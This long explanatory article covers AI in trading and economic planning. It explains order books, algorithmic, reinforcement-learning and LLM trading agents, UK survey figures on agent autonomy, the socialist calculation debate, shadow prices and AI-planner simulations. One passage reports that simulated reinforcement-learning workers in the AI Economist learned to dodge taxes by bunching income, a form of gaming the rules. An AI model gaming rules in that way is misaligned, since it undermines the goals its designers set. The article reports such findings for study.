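# AI-run economies and high-speed markets: efficiency against human control and transparency

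## What AI already decides in markets and economies

In an AI-run economy, AI systems rather than people would decide where money, goods and credit go. No country has such an economy, but computer programs already do much of the buying and selling in financial markets, and lenders use models to judge who gets a loan. AI agents, a newer kind of system, can carry out a task from start to finish, taking actions such as placing orders or paying rather than only giving advice. Economists, computer scientists, regulators and financial firms disagree about how much more to hand over to AI. Supporters expect less waste and better prices, while critics expect that people will no longer know what happens to their money and so will lose the power to stop a bad decision.

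The disagreement covers two different jobs, one of which is planning. Suppose a country has 1,000 tonnes of steel, and a shipyard and a carmaker both want all of it. A planner gathers facts about each and decides how many tonnes each receives, and neither can outbid the other. An AI planner would do this work in place of a ministry. Using AI to plan a whole economy remains a proposal, but similar decisions are already common on a small scale. A retailer's software decides which shop gets the stock, and a lender's model decides which applicants get credit.

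The other job is trading. The shipyard and the carmaker each have an AI agent that bids for steel on their behalf, and the price determines who gets it. No person or machine decides the overall result. A planner's mistake affects everybody at once, but there is only one system to inspect. A single trading agent usually has little power, and trouble is more likely to come from thousands of them reacting to one another. Most of the evidence about what AI does today concerns trading, particularly financial trading, so it helps to know how an exchange turns orders into prices.

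### How orders become prices

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Offers to buy are called bids. Here is a small order book for an invented company, before and after someone sells 500 shares at whatever prices buyers are offering.

| Side | Price | Shares before the sale | Shares after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | £10.05 | 300 | 300 |
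| Offer to sell | £10.02 | 200 | 200 |
| Offer to sell | £10.01 | 100 | 100 |
| Bid | £9.99 | 100 | 0 |
| Bid | £9.98 | 200 | 0 |
| Bid | £9.95 | 300 | 100 |

The exchange matches the sale with the best bid first. The seller gets £9.99 for 100 shares, then £9.98 for 200, then £9.95 for the last 200, which comes to £4,985, or £9.97 a share. The sale lowers the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer from £10.00 to £9.98 and widens the gap between them from 2p to 6p. Selling another 100 shares would use up the remaining bids, and the next seller would find no buyer until someone posted a new one.

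Liquidity is how much can be traded quickly without moving the price much, and this order book has little of it. If buyers had bid for 5,000 shares at £9.99, the same sale would not have moved the price. Much of the liquidity on real exchanges comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker bidding £9.99 and offering at £10.01 makes 2p on each share it buys and resells. The risk is that a seller knows something the market maker doesn't, and leaves it holding shares that are about to lose value.

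After a sale of 500 shares, the market maker has to guess why the seller sold. If the seller has learned that the company lost a big customer, £10.00 was too high and the market maker should lower both quotes. If the seller simply needed cash, the price should drift back up. Economists call the process by which new information enters prices price discovery, and it consists largely of traders repeatedly making this guess. When many of them guess the worst and withdraw their bids together, prices can collapse for reasons unrelated to the companies, as US share prices briefly did in the flash crash of May 2010.

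### Three kinds of trading program

Computer programs now make most of the trading judgments that people once made by eye. In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading is the branch of algorithmic trading that depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. These terms describe speed and automation but imply little about intelligence, since the program behind a very fast trade may be very simple.

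The simplest kind follows fixed rules. Our seller of 500 shares lost money by selling all at once, so a program might instead sell 20 shares every few minutes to give the bids time to refill. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a body led by market firms, describes a common version that splits and schedules an order to try to match the day's average price, weighted by volume. An AI model may forecast the day's prices and volumes, but the program then follows written rules to split and schedule the order. Anyone who can read the code can find out what the program will do with a given forecast.

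A second kind uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat what has earned reward. A developer might reward a market-making program for profit, penalise it for accumulating shares, and let it try different quotes over many thousands of trades. The program may learn to widen its quotes after every large sale. People chose the reward and the limits but didn't write that rule, so they have to learn from testing much of what they could once learn by reading the code. In an example from FMSB, a learning agent does not detect that its own selling caused a short-term fall in price, so it treats the fall as a signal to sell and sells faster. In the little book above, such an agent would sell 500 shares, the best bid would drop to £9.95, and the agent would treat the drop as a signal to sell more.

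The newest trading programs are agents built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can reason in words. An agent's owner can give it an instruction no older trading program could have used, such as "cut our holdings in shipping if the strike looks likely to spread". The agent then reads the news, assesses whether the strike is likely to spread and sends orders through a broker's software. It can handle a wider range of tasks than older programs, but it is slower because producing and acting on text takes far longer than applying a numerical rule. For now, this keeps LLMs out of the fastest trading.

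Large dealers combine these techniques, which makes it hard to say what "the AI" decided. One of FMSB's illustrative cases is a currency dealer that quotes prices to clients all day. LLMs first turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into a numerical signal of market mood. Because LLMs are slow, this happens several steps away from any client or exchange. A second layer of models uses the signal to forecast prices and client demand, checks the dealer's existing positions against the risk it is willing to take, and estimates what each trade would cost. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the quotes and picks how, where and when to trade. Finally, automatic checks outside the AI stop any order that breaches a limit on price, size or position. If this dealer sells euros at a bad moment, the language model may have misread a speech, the forecast may have given the signal too much weight,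 or the reinforcement learning system may have adjusted the quotes too much.

### From advice to unrestricted action

A program's capability doesn't determine how much it may do alone. A firm may let a crude rule send thousands of orders a minute but allow a very capable LLM only to write memos. The best available count of what firms permit comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026. It is the Bank's fourth survey of AI with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. The survey sorts agents into four levels of autonomy. The table below applies these levels to a fund manager who holds the 500 shares, and adds a fifth for the far end of the scale. The percentages come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news account of the results.

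| Level | What the agent may do | With the 500 shares | Firms reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommend; a person decides and acts | It suggests a sale, and the manager places the order | 80% |
| Action within set rules | Carry out actions inside limits fixed beforehand | The manager orders a sale, and the agent sells, never below £9.95 | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | Act alone, except that some actions need approval | It chooses to sell, but asks before any order above 300 shares | 22% |
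| Broad autonomy | Start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time | It decides whether to sell and how, and the manager looks at the results later | 2% |
| Unrestricted action | Anything, with no limits and no supervision | It can trade the entire fund, and nobody is in a position to stop it | Not a category in the survey |

People often describe the safe part of this scale as having a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Only the first level guarantees this for every action. At the second level, the person approves the rules in advance, and the agent may then act thousands of times without further approval.

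### How far firms have gone

The survey received answers from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The detailed questions about agents went only to the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, and the percentages in the table describe only those firms.

The headline figure that 80% of firms have deployed AI agents includes systems that only advise. The share of firms with agents for decision support is also 80%, so practically every firm with any agent has one that advises. If only systems that take actions count as agents, 80% is too high. The published figures give only a range for the share of these firms with an agent that acts, between 46% and 70%, because one firm can run agents at several of the four levels.

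A firm can count as a heavy user of AI agents even if none of them handles money. Firms most often use agents for office productivity and for writing code. DIGIT reports that 16% have agents that communicate automatically with customers, and 34% have or plan them. For executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, at most 9% have agents or plan to have them in the coming year.

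The 2% of firms with broadly autonomous agents amounts to about two of the 105 surveyed, so one more or one fewer would change the figure by half. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions both changed after 2024, so the rise from 75% to 86% is only a rough guide to growth, and that the results describe the firms that took part rather than the whole sector. Firms also reported on themselves. The percentages count all firms equally, but AI use is concentrated in a few of them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the ten respondents with the most AI account for 43% of all the systems reported and 62% of those that firms rate as highly material, meaning most important to their business. The 2% figure therefore badly understates how much money broadly autonomous agents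 could reach if the two firms are giants, and overstates it if they are small start-ups.

Comparing the new figure with the one from the Bank's previous survey doesn't show whether full autonomy has grown. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that one in 50 uses of AI were fully autonomous in the previous survey. The new figure is also one in 50, but it is a share of firms.

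The same survey found that firms also delegate decisions to systems built by others, which gets less attention. Outside suppliers provide 39% of the reported AI systems. They provide 53% of the highly material ones, up from 35% two years before. Lewis Silkin notes that three companies account for 79% of the reported relationships with cloud and computing providers, and that the three largest sellers of access to AI models account for 54% of the reported relationships in that market. For systems they build themselves, 77% of firms say they rely on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems they buy. For highly material systems they buy, 81% rely on the supplier's assurances and the contract. A bank may keep a person in charge of every decision without anyone on its staff knowing how the system produced its advice.

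Surveys from elsewhere give very different totals. The main international one is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). In June, CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cited a Cambridge figure of 52% of finance firms already using agentic AI, meaning AI that can make decisions and act without step-by-step direction. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of what appears to be the same survey, more cautiously reports that just over half are experimenting and about 21% have got beyond the pilot stage. In Hong Kong the share is 13%, with another 56% planning to start, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, a news report on a study conducted between January and July 2026. Firms there plan to begin with back-office work, customer identity checks and money-laundering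 detection. The 80%, 52% and 13% figures don't show that London is six times as automated as Hong Kong, because a trial with one tool can count as "use" in one survey but not in another.

### Trading desks and private investors

In February 2026, an FMSB review concluded that trading systems use AI but do not run with full autonomy. AI is most often used in small modules that forecast a price, measure liquidity or recommend an exchange. FMSB knew of no generative AI (models that produce new text or other content, including LLMs) in direct trading. The evidence comes from conversations with practitioners, not a count. The review also judged that there is currently no clear need for a separate regulatory framework for AI in trading, a conclusion in which FMSB's members have an interest.

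Whether a system counts as autonomous also depends on the definition. FMSB does not consider a system fully autonomous if people supervise it and can step in. By that definition, a market-making program that sets its own quotes all day while a trader watches a screen is not fully autonomous, even if nobody approves its trades. Under the Bank's categories, the same program might well count as broadly autonomous, because it starts and finishes trades with little human involvement at the time. The review notes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions.

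The distinction also helps in interpreting a November 2026 report about some of the largest firms. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that retells a Financial Times story. This probably refers to the newer learning and language systems. It doesn't necessarily mean that a person at each firm chooses every order.

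Private investors have no such house rules. The FCA noted in October 2026 that AI agents can already search across financial products, manage payments and investments, and deal with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest. Most of this use is presumably advice from a general-purpose chatbot, which is the first level of the scale. But a customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account and lets it place orders can move the account up several levels in an afternoon. A bank that did the same would normally have a risk department to set limits and a desk to watch the results, while the customer has only the limits that the broker and the agent's developer provide. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if things go wrong after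 they act on advice from a general-purpose AI tool.

Regulators expect professional firms to give AI more autonomy too. *The Mills Review*, an FCA study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026, describes firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, foresaw agents that devise trading strategies as well as carry them out. According to CNA, she acknowledged that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks, but thought this could change quickly. But when the Bank and the FCA asked firms about the next twelve months, fewer than one in ten expected to have an agent executing trades.

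## The case that AI could plan an economy better than markets do

Trading agents leave the overall result to prices, but supporters of planning see the market as a slow and wasteful way of calculating that result. They think a good enough computer could calculate it directly.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist. In the 1930s, critics such as Friedrich Hayek argued that no socialist state could solve the thousands of equations needed to find the right prices. Lange replied that planners could find them by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In his 1967 paper *The Computer and the Market*, he called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age" and argued that planners could now solve the equations on a computer in less than a second.

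Lange complained that the old device of the market is slow and overshoots. If pork is expensive this year, many farmers will raise pigs, and next year there will be too much pork and the price will collapse. Every price change also makes some people richer and others poorer. A computer can try out wrong prices without anyone losing money on them.

Lange didn't want to abolish the market. He accepted that some problems would be too big for any computer, and he expected shops to go on selling consumer goods at market prices. His strongest case for the computer was long-term investment. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions; for example, nobody wanted a television set before there was a television industry. Lange thought planners should make such decisions by setting a goal for the whole economy and calculating future prices from it.

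### How a computed plan works

The calculated prices are called shadow prices, and a very small economy is enough to show where they come from. Suppose a village has 100 hours of labour and 80 sacks of grain. A barrel of beer takes two hours and one sack, and a batch of bread takes one hour and one sack. The planner has decided that a barrel is worth 3 points and a batch 2. If the village makes x barrels and y batches, the planner's problem is to make 3x + 2y as large as possible while keeping within two limits:

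- labour: 2x + y ≤ 100
- grain: x + y ≤ 80

| Plan | Barrels of beer | Batches of bread | Hours used | Sacks used | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only beer | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Only bread | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Best plan | 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 180 |

Making only beer wastes grain, and making only bread wastes labour. The best plan uses up both.

If the village has one more hour of labour, the best plan becomes 21 barrels and 59 batches, worth 181 points. If it has one more sack of grain instead, the best plan becomes 19 barrels and 62 batches, also worth 181. An extra unit of either resource adds one point, so each has a shadow price of 1.

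These numbers can do much of what market prices do. Say the baker thinks of a cake that takes one hour of labour and two sacks of grain and is worth 2.5 points. At shadow prices, the labour and grain are worth 3 points, so the cake would use up resources that could produce more elsewhere. The baker can work this out without knowing anything about beer. In a market, he would learn the same thing from the prices of grain and labour.

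The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed this method, now called linear programming, in the late 1930s. It also produces values that he called "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations". Western economists called them shadow prices, as Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the Nobel economics prize with Kantorovich, noted in his prize lecture. In his own lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), Kantorovich explained why a planned economy needs these values. No centre can direct everything, so local managers need a way to check whether a decision that looks good to them is also good for the whole economy.

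The village also shows the limits of shadow prices. The price of labour stays at 1 only while the village has between 80 and 160 hours. Beyond 160, all the grain is already going into beer, so another hour is worth nothing. At the best plan, each good is worth exactly what it costs to make, 3 points for beer and 2 for bread. The brewer and the baker can tell from these prices that both goods are worth making, but not how much of each to make, so the planner still has to send them quantities.

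The best plan also depends on the points the planner gives each good. If the planner values beer at 5 instead of 3, the best plan is 50 barrels of beer and no bread. The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks planners have no good way around this problem (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). A firm can aim for profit because the market sets its prices, but planners of a whole economy set the prices themselves, so profit gives them no independent goal. Kantorovich's answer was to fix the proportions in advance, such as the number of towels for each nappy, and then produce as much as possible in those proportions, but somebody still has to choose them.

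### Planning for millions of goods

Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, have worked out one of the most detailed schemes for planning a real economy. *Economic planning, computers and labor values* (1999) starts from the failures of Soviet planning. In the mid-1980s the Soviet economy produced about 24 million different items, but the central planning agency balanced supply and use for only 2,000 of them, and all the planning bodies together tracked around 200,000. A factory could therefore meet its targets and still fail to make the part its customers needed. Many economists concluded that no central agency could plan in enough detail, but Cockshott and Cottrell think one could with better computers.

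In their scheme, planners first set targets for consumer goods. A computer then works out everything those goods require, from cars to steel and from steel to coal, and checks whether there are enough workers and machines. If there aren't, the planners trim the targets and try again. They measure cost in hours of labour, and workers receive tokens for the hours they work. Shops sell goods at whatever number of tokens clears the shelves. If a coat takes ten hours to make, counting the labour in its cloth and buttons, the next plan will include more coats if it sells for twelve tokens and fewer if it sells for eight.

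So even this scheme keeps consumer prices and uses data on what people buy. If Lange meant that a computer could find the best plan without trial and error in the shops, planners would need to know beforehand how much of everything people would buy at every price, which Cockshott and Cottrell call "far-fetched".

Cockshott and Cottrell also estimated the computing time. For an economy with 10 million products, the textbook method of finding each product's labour content needs 10²¹ multiplications. A machine doing 10 billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. But most products go directly into only a few others, so nearly all the entries in the calculation are zeros. They assumed that each product has 631 direct inputs on average. If the program skips the zeros and improves an approximate answer step by step, the same machine needs about six seconds. They concluded that planners could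 update labour values every day and prepare a new plan every week.

Finding the best plan, however, is harder than finding labour values, so they accept a less than optimal one. Their program gives each industry a score of 1 − (target ÷ output). An industry that exactly meets its target scores 0, one that produces half of it scores −1, and one that produces double scores only 0.5, so a shortage lowers the score more than a surplus raises it. The program then moves materials from the industries with the highest scores to those with the lowest, and repeats this until the total score hardly improves. It may stop at a decent plan and miss a much better one.

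Shalizi's estimate of how long it would take to find a plan close to the best was far more discouraging. A coat in Moscow is no use to somebody in Smolensk, so a plan has to treat coats in the two cities as separate goods. With 12 million products in 1,000 places, there are 12 billion quantities to choose. For the best general methods he knew of, the computing time guaranteed to be enough grows roughly as the number of quantities to the power of 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Even if a computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second, it would need about a thousand years for 12 billion. Calculating only the shadow prices, and letting managers buy and sell at them, would be no quicker.

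The two estimates are compatible because they describe different tasks. Shalizi's figure is an upper limit that covers even the hardest problems of that size, and a real economy might be easier. Cockshott and Cottrell reasonably defend their rougher plan by arguing that no real market reaches the best outcome either. But the question then becomes whether a rough plan beats a rough market, which their computing times can't answer.

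Fixed costs make the planner's task harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if the plane is nearly empty, and the planner can't schedule half a flight. Shalizi points out that no general method solves large problems of this kind efficiently. Fixed costs cause trouble for markets too, by encouraging monopoly.

In 1975 Kantorovich was optimistic about planning, but his main worries were about problems that faster computers do little to solve. Planners often had to construct data that nobody had needed before, and much of it contained large errors. Models described factories better than they described what consumers wanted. And a plan could succeed only if people had a personal interest in reporting the truth.

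### A computed price for electricity

Electricity grids already use a calculation like the village's, on a much larger scale. Supply has to match demand from second to second, which leaves no time for haggling. In much of the United States, the grid operator therefore solves a planning problem about every five minutes. Power plant owners submit offers stating how much each plant can produce and at what price. The operator's software looks for the cheapest combination that meets demand everywhere without overloading a power line.

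In a simple example, a coastal town needs 50 megawatts and a city needs 100. A plant on the coast offers up to 200 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a plant in the city offers up to 100 at $50. If the line between them had no limit, the coastal plant would supply everyone for $3,000 an hour. If the line can carry only 60 megawatts, the coastal plant produces 110, of which 60 go to the city, and the city's plant produces the remaining 40. The total cost rises to $4,200 an hour.

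The same calculation produces local prices. Supplying one more megawatt for an hour would cost $20 on the coast and $50 in the city, so those are the local prices. One more megawatt of capacity on the line would save $30 an hour, which is the line's shadow price. In the village, such numbers were used only to guide the plan, but here plants and buyers settle their bills with them. Investors can also see from the price difference that a new line, or a new plant in the city, might be profitable.

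For Lange's supporters this is an encouraging case, since a computer does the market's arithmetic for a whole region every few minutes. But the operator knows that power costs $20 on the coast and $50 in the city only because the plants' owners offered it at those prices. Owners can also exploit the operator's reliance on their offers. The city needs the last 40 megawatts from its own plant, so the owner could offer them at $200 and still sell them, which would quadruple the price in the city. Operators and regulators therefore monitor offers and cap those from plants with little competition. The grid is also unusually easy to plan, because it has one uniform product and equipment that engineers can measure. A planner of the whole economy would not have the outside prices for fuel, labour and new turbines that owners now use to work out their offers.

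### What AI might add

Lange's computer solved equations that people had already written. AI might also help write the equations, by collecting facts that official forms have never recorded. In 1993, Cottrell and Cockshott hoped in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, would help with planning. They observed that a butterfly finds nectar without adding up costs in money or any other common unit, and suggested that a planning system might likewise balance many needs at once.

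Large language models have revived the idea. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu asks whether a technology that can absorb and organise so much data might make central planning more efficient than markets. He calls "AI socialism" an interesting thought experiment but a superficial answer to Hayek, and he would worry about the concentration of power even if AI could do all the calculations.

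The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig take the possibility more seriously in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). Hitzig's slides for a workshop that September list OpenAI as one of her two affiliations. In the paper, they ask who should own and control the parts of a business, and how AI would change the answer.

The model has two managers, say of cafés, and a headquarters. Each of the three can put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. They divide the proceeds afterwards, and how hard each works depends on the share they expect. Ownership affects that share. A manager who owns her café could run it alone if talks with headquarters broke down, so she can bargain for more and has more reason to make the effort. If headquarters owns the ovens, she can't run the café without its agreement, which weakens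 her bargaining position.

But headquarters can make the two cafés work better together, for instance by planning their deliveries jointly. Two numbers describe the trade-off. One, written λ, is how many times more a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés rather than just hers. The other, α, compares what her effort yields when she works alone with what it yields when she works with headquarters. If she would get a fifth as much alone, α is 0.2. Central ownership is sure to be better when

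λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from the rule for dividing the proceeds. The rule considers every order in which the three parties could join the business one at a time, and pays each the average of what they add on joining. In half of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, which is when joint direction raises what she adds. Working alone therefore counts three times as heavily. With α at 0.2, joint direction has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

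Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point by assuming that a manager cannot pass on what she knows about her neighbourhood. Even if headquarters owns both cafés' ovens, when it deals with one manager, the other café's ovens are useless without the other manager's knowledge. Joint ownership therefore no longer strengthens anybody's incentives, and managers still lose their fallback if headquarters owns the ovens, so the managers should own the cafés.

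AI changes this result in two ways. First, it turns local knowledge into data. A model trained on till receipts, recordings and sensor readings may learn much of what the manager knows, and headquarters can then copy it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of customers loyal to peppermint ice cream. Once, only a local shopkeeper would have known about them, but Walmart's analysts can now find them in sales data. When the knowledge can move, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

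The second is by letting headquarters handle more information. Suppose there are N similar cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them. Central ownership is then sure to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a λ above 12 is enough to make central ownership better if headquarters can keep track of ten cafés. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, a λ above about 1.2 is enough. Both formulas give sufficient conditions, so central ownership can still be better when those conditions aren't met.

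If this is right, AI should lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest US retailers' share of the industry has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But most of that change came well before modern AI, and cheaper transport or mergers could produce the same pattern. In a more direct trial, Anthropic let an LLM run a small shop, but the shop failed to make a profit.

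Another assumption of the model is that knowledge flows towards the centre. In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb argues that it could equally flow outwards. A café chain's headquarters has expertise in marketing and supply, but an independent owner with a good AI system might no longer need a headquarters for either. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters most. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether powerful AI stays in a few hands or spreads as widely as personal computers did.

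People may also withhold what they know. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), a preliminary draft, reports a large online survey experiment with full-time workers in the United States. When workers learned that data about their work could train AI to replace them, they held back some of their expertise. In the café model, the manager would notice headquarters recording her and keep her best ideas to herself. Local knowledge may then remain with the people who have it, even though a computer could store it.

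Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge other limits. AI does worse on rare cases with little data, signals take time to travel, and laws may require a person to decide. They expect these exceptions to matter less as AI improves, but that follows largely from their assumption that AI will be able to do all the cognitive work people can.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from a firm to an economy. Headquarters in the model can tell whether it is doing well because it buys beans and sells coffee at prices that other people helped to set. If a single planner ran everything, those prices would have to come from somewhere else. Goldfarb also has doubts about this step, and leaves it to others to judge how far the model applies to socialism. The model does support more planning inside large firms, which is compatible with plenty of competition between them.

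### Planners in simulated economies

A few research groups have let AI systems set economic policy in small artificial worlds. The systems chose rules for taxing or sharing income but did not plan production directly, and people or other programs decided how to respond to the rules.

The best-known AI planner is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues described in *Science Advances* in 2022. Simulated workers, some better at building than others, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. A planner program sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the workers adjust to it. Both use reinforcement learning. The planner's reward is total income multiplied by a measure of equality, so it gains little by making everyone equally poor or by making one worker very rich.

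In the paper's first version, from 2020, the learned taxes beat the best of the standard schedules by 16% on this combined score. One of those standard schedules came from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The simulated workers learned to dodge taxes by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others, but the learned taxes still scored higher. When the researchers tried a learned schedule on human players, however, it did only about as well as Saez's formula on the same score. Much of the advantage seems to have depended on how the simulated workers behaved.

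In the 2022 study *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, let people choose the goal. Four players received unequal sums of money and decided how much to put into a common fund over ten rounds. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players. If the rule splits the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, so each player keeps more money by letting the others contribute. The researchers trained an AI system on simulated players, modelled on real ones, to find a rule that would win votes. Real players then tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, and a majority voted for the AI's. That rule compensated players who had started with less and gave little to those who held back most of their money.

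This partly answers the worry about who sets the points in the village, since the AI had to please voters rather than follow a formula from its designers. But the voters were judging a division among four people in a game they had played themselves, and citizens can't try out two national plans and compare them in the same way.

In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues replaced the simulated workers with language models. They gave up to 100 LLM workers backgrounds based on US census data and asked them how much they would work under different taxes. Another LLM proposed the tax rates and found schedules that raised the simulated workers' welfare above what Saez's formula achieved. These workers can respond to a wider range of policies than those in the AI Economist, but their answers are a language model's guesses about what such people would do. Given the 2020 result with human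 players, the gain needs to be tested on real people.

Simulations like these are good for finding loopholes in a tax before anyone has to pay it, and for comparing rules once people agree on a goal. They are much less useful for judging whether a planner could run an economy, because the researchers give the planner accurate records that it doesn't have to gather. Workers in the AI Economist's simulation also never invent anything, so its planner only ever deals with wood, stone and houses.

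## The case that no planner can know enough, however good the computer

Critics of planning think that most of the work of running an economy is finding out the facts, and that a faster computer helps little with this. The best-known critics belong to the Austrian school, economists who study how markets cope with people's ignorance. People often reduce their case to the knowledge problem, Friedrich Hayek's claim that the facts a planner needs are dispersed, partly unspoken and never available to one mind. But they also make other claims, and AI weakens some parts of their case much more than others.

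### When bread loses value

The best plan for the village with 100 hours of labour and 80 sacks of grain was to make 20 barrels of beer, worth 3 points each, and 60 batches of bread, worth 2 each. Suppose people come to like bread less, so that a batch is really worth only 1.2.

| Plan | Points if bread is worth 2 | Points if bread is worth 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 barrels, no bread | 150 | 150 |
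| 80 batches, no beer | 160 | 96 |
| 20 barrels and 60 batches | 180 | 132 |

The old plan now yields 132 points, while making only beer would yield 150. However fast the planner's computer is, it will keep producing the old plan until somebody changes the value of bread from 2 points to 1.2. But the old plan remains the best as long as bread is worth between 1.5 and 3 points, so the planner could safely miss a fall to 1.6.

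In a market, the baker would soon notice that he spends 2 points, one on an hour of labour and one on a sack of grain, to make a batch that sells for 1.2. He bakes less and buys less grain, so the price of grain falls. The brewer, who still gets 3 points a barrel, can now afford to pay more for labour. In the end grain costs nothing, labour costs 1.5 and nobody bakes, all without the brewer having to learn why people stopped eating bread.

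A planner could find out too. If the village shops sold bread for tokens, as in Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme, unsold loaves would show the change within days. A shift in what shoppers want is probably the easiest kind of change for a planner to detect, and most of the Austrian case is about changes that are harder to detect.

### Prices for things that nobody sells

The debate began in Vienna after the First World War, when the economist Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown a government could plan a complex economy, perhaps even without money. Ludwig von Mises (1920) replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that such a government would have no way to work out costs.

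Mises accepted that planners could learn what consumers want. In his imagined socialist state, people receive coupons for goods and swap them. If one cigar trades for five cigarettes, officials can see that and adjust production. His objection concerned things consumers never buy, such as iron, coal and machines. The state owns all of them, so nobody trades them and they have no prices.

Suppose the state is considering a new railway. Building it will use labour, iron and coal, and running it will make some goods cheaper to transport. A private company would put a price on each item and compare the totals. Mises thought planners would have only a list of quantities of different things, and would have to rely on vague estimates.

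He also argued that hours of labour couldn't replace prices. One product might need eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, and another might need nine hours and one unit. If each unit takes an hour to produce, both products take ten hours of labour in total, but the first uses twice as much of the material, which matters if nature provides only a limited amount. This is a real difficulty for Cockshott and Cottrell, who measure cost in hours of labour.

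Shadow prices answer much of the rest. In the original plan, an hour of labour and a sack of grain were each worth one point, so their values could be added up even though nobody had sold either. Mises came close to this idea. He accepted that planners might value a machine by working out what people would lose without it, but denied that they could express such values in a common unit like money. Vienneau's blog post *Is Socialism Possible* (2023) suggests that Mises didn't understand shadow prices well. That seems fair as a criticism of his strongest claim, though he was writing in 1920, nearly two decades before Kantorovich developed his method.

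Better computing has damaged this argument more than any other Austrian one, and its modern defenders now argue differently. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that computation can't replace the discovery that takes place when firms compete. They question whether planning can achieve the aims of socialism, but don't dispute the aims themselves. Without profits and losses, they think, planners can't tell which of the many technically possible projects are worth doing.

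The economist Lynne Kiesling makes a similar point in *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem. She distinguishes computation, such as solving the village's equations, from economic calculation, which means judging what people must give up to have something. She thinks economic calculation depends on personal judgements that exist only in human minds. A machine can work with these judgements once people supply them, but it has no preferences of its own from which to derive the 3 and the 2.

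### Facts that never reach the centre

Hayek (1945) began *The Use of Knowledge in Society* by conceding that if planners had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". He also agreed that they would need something like shadow prices. But he objected that nobody ever has all the information, because it exists only as scattered and sometimes contradictory pieces in different people's heads.

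Hayek had in mind facts such as which steamer is about to leave half empty, or which machine is standing idle. Knowing them can be as useful as knowing a better production technique, but they may be out of date within days. He also thought such facts could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place or quality. The village's records might show 80 sacks of grain, while the baker knows that ten of them are damp and won't last the week.

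He also thought planners underestimated how often things change. National totals look steady only because people keep adjusting, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. Mises Wire's *AI Lacks the Entrepreneurial Intelligence to Plan an Economy*, an article from an institute that promotes Austrian economics, compares the solution to a planner's equations to a list of ingredients without cooking instructions. People still have to work out how to produce the quantities, and conditions may change before they finish.

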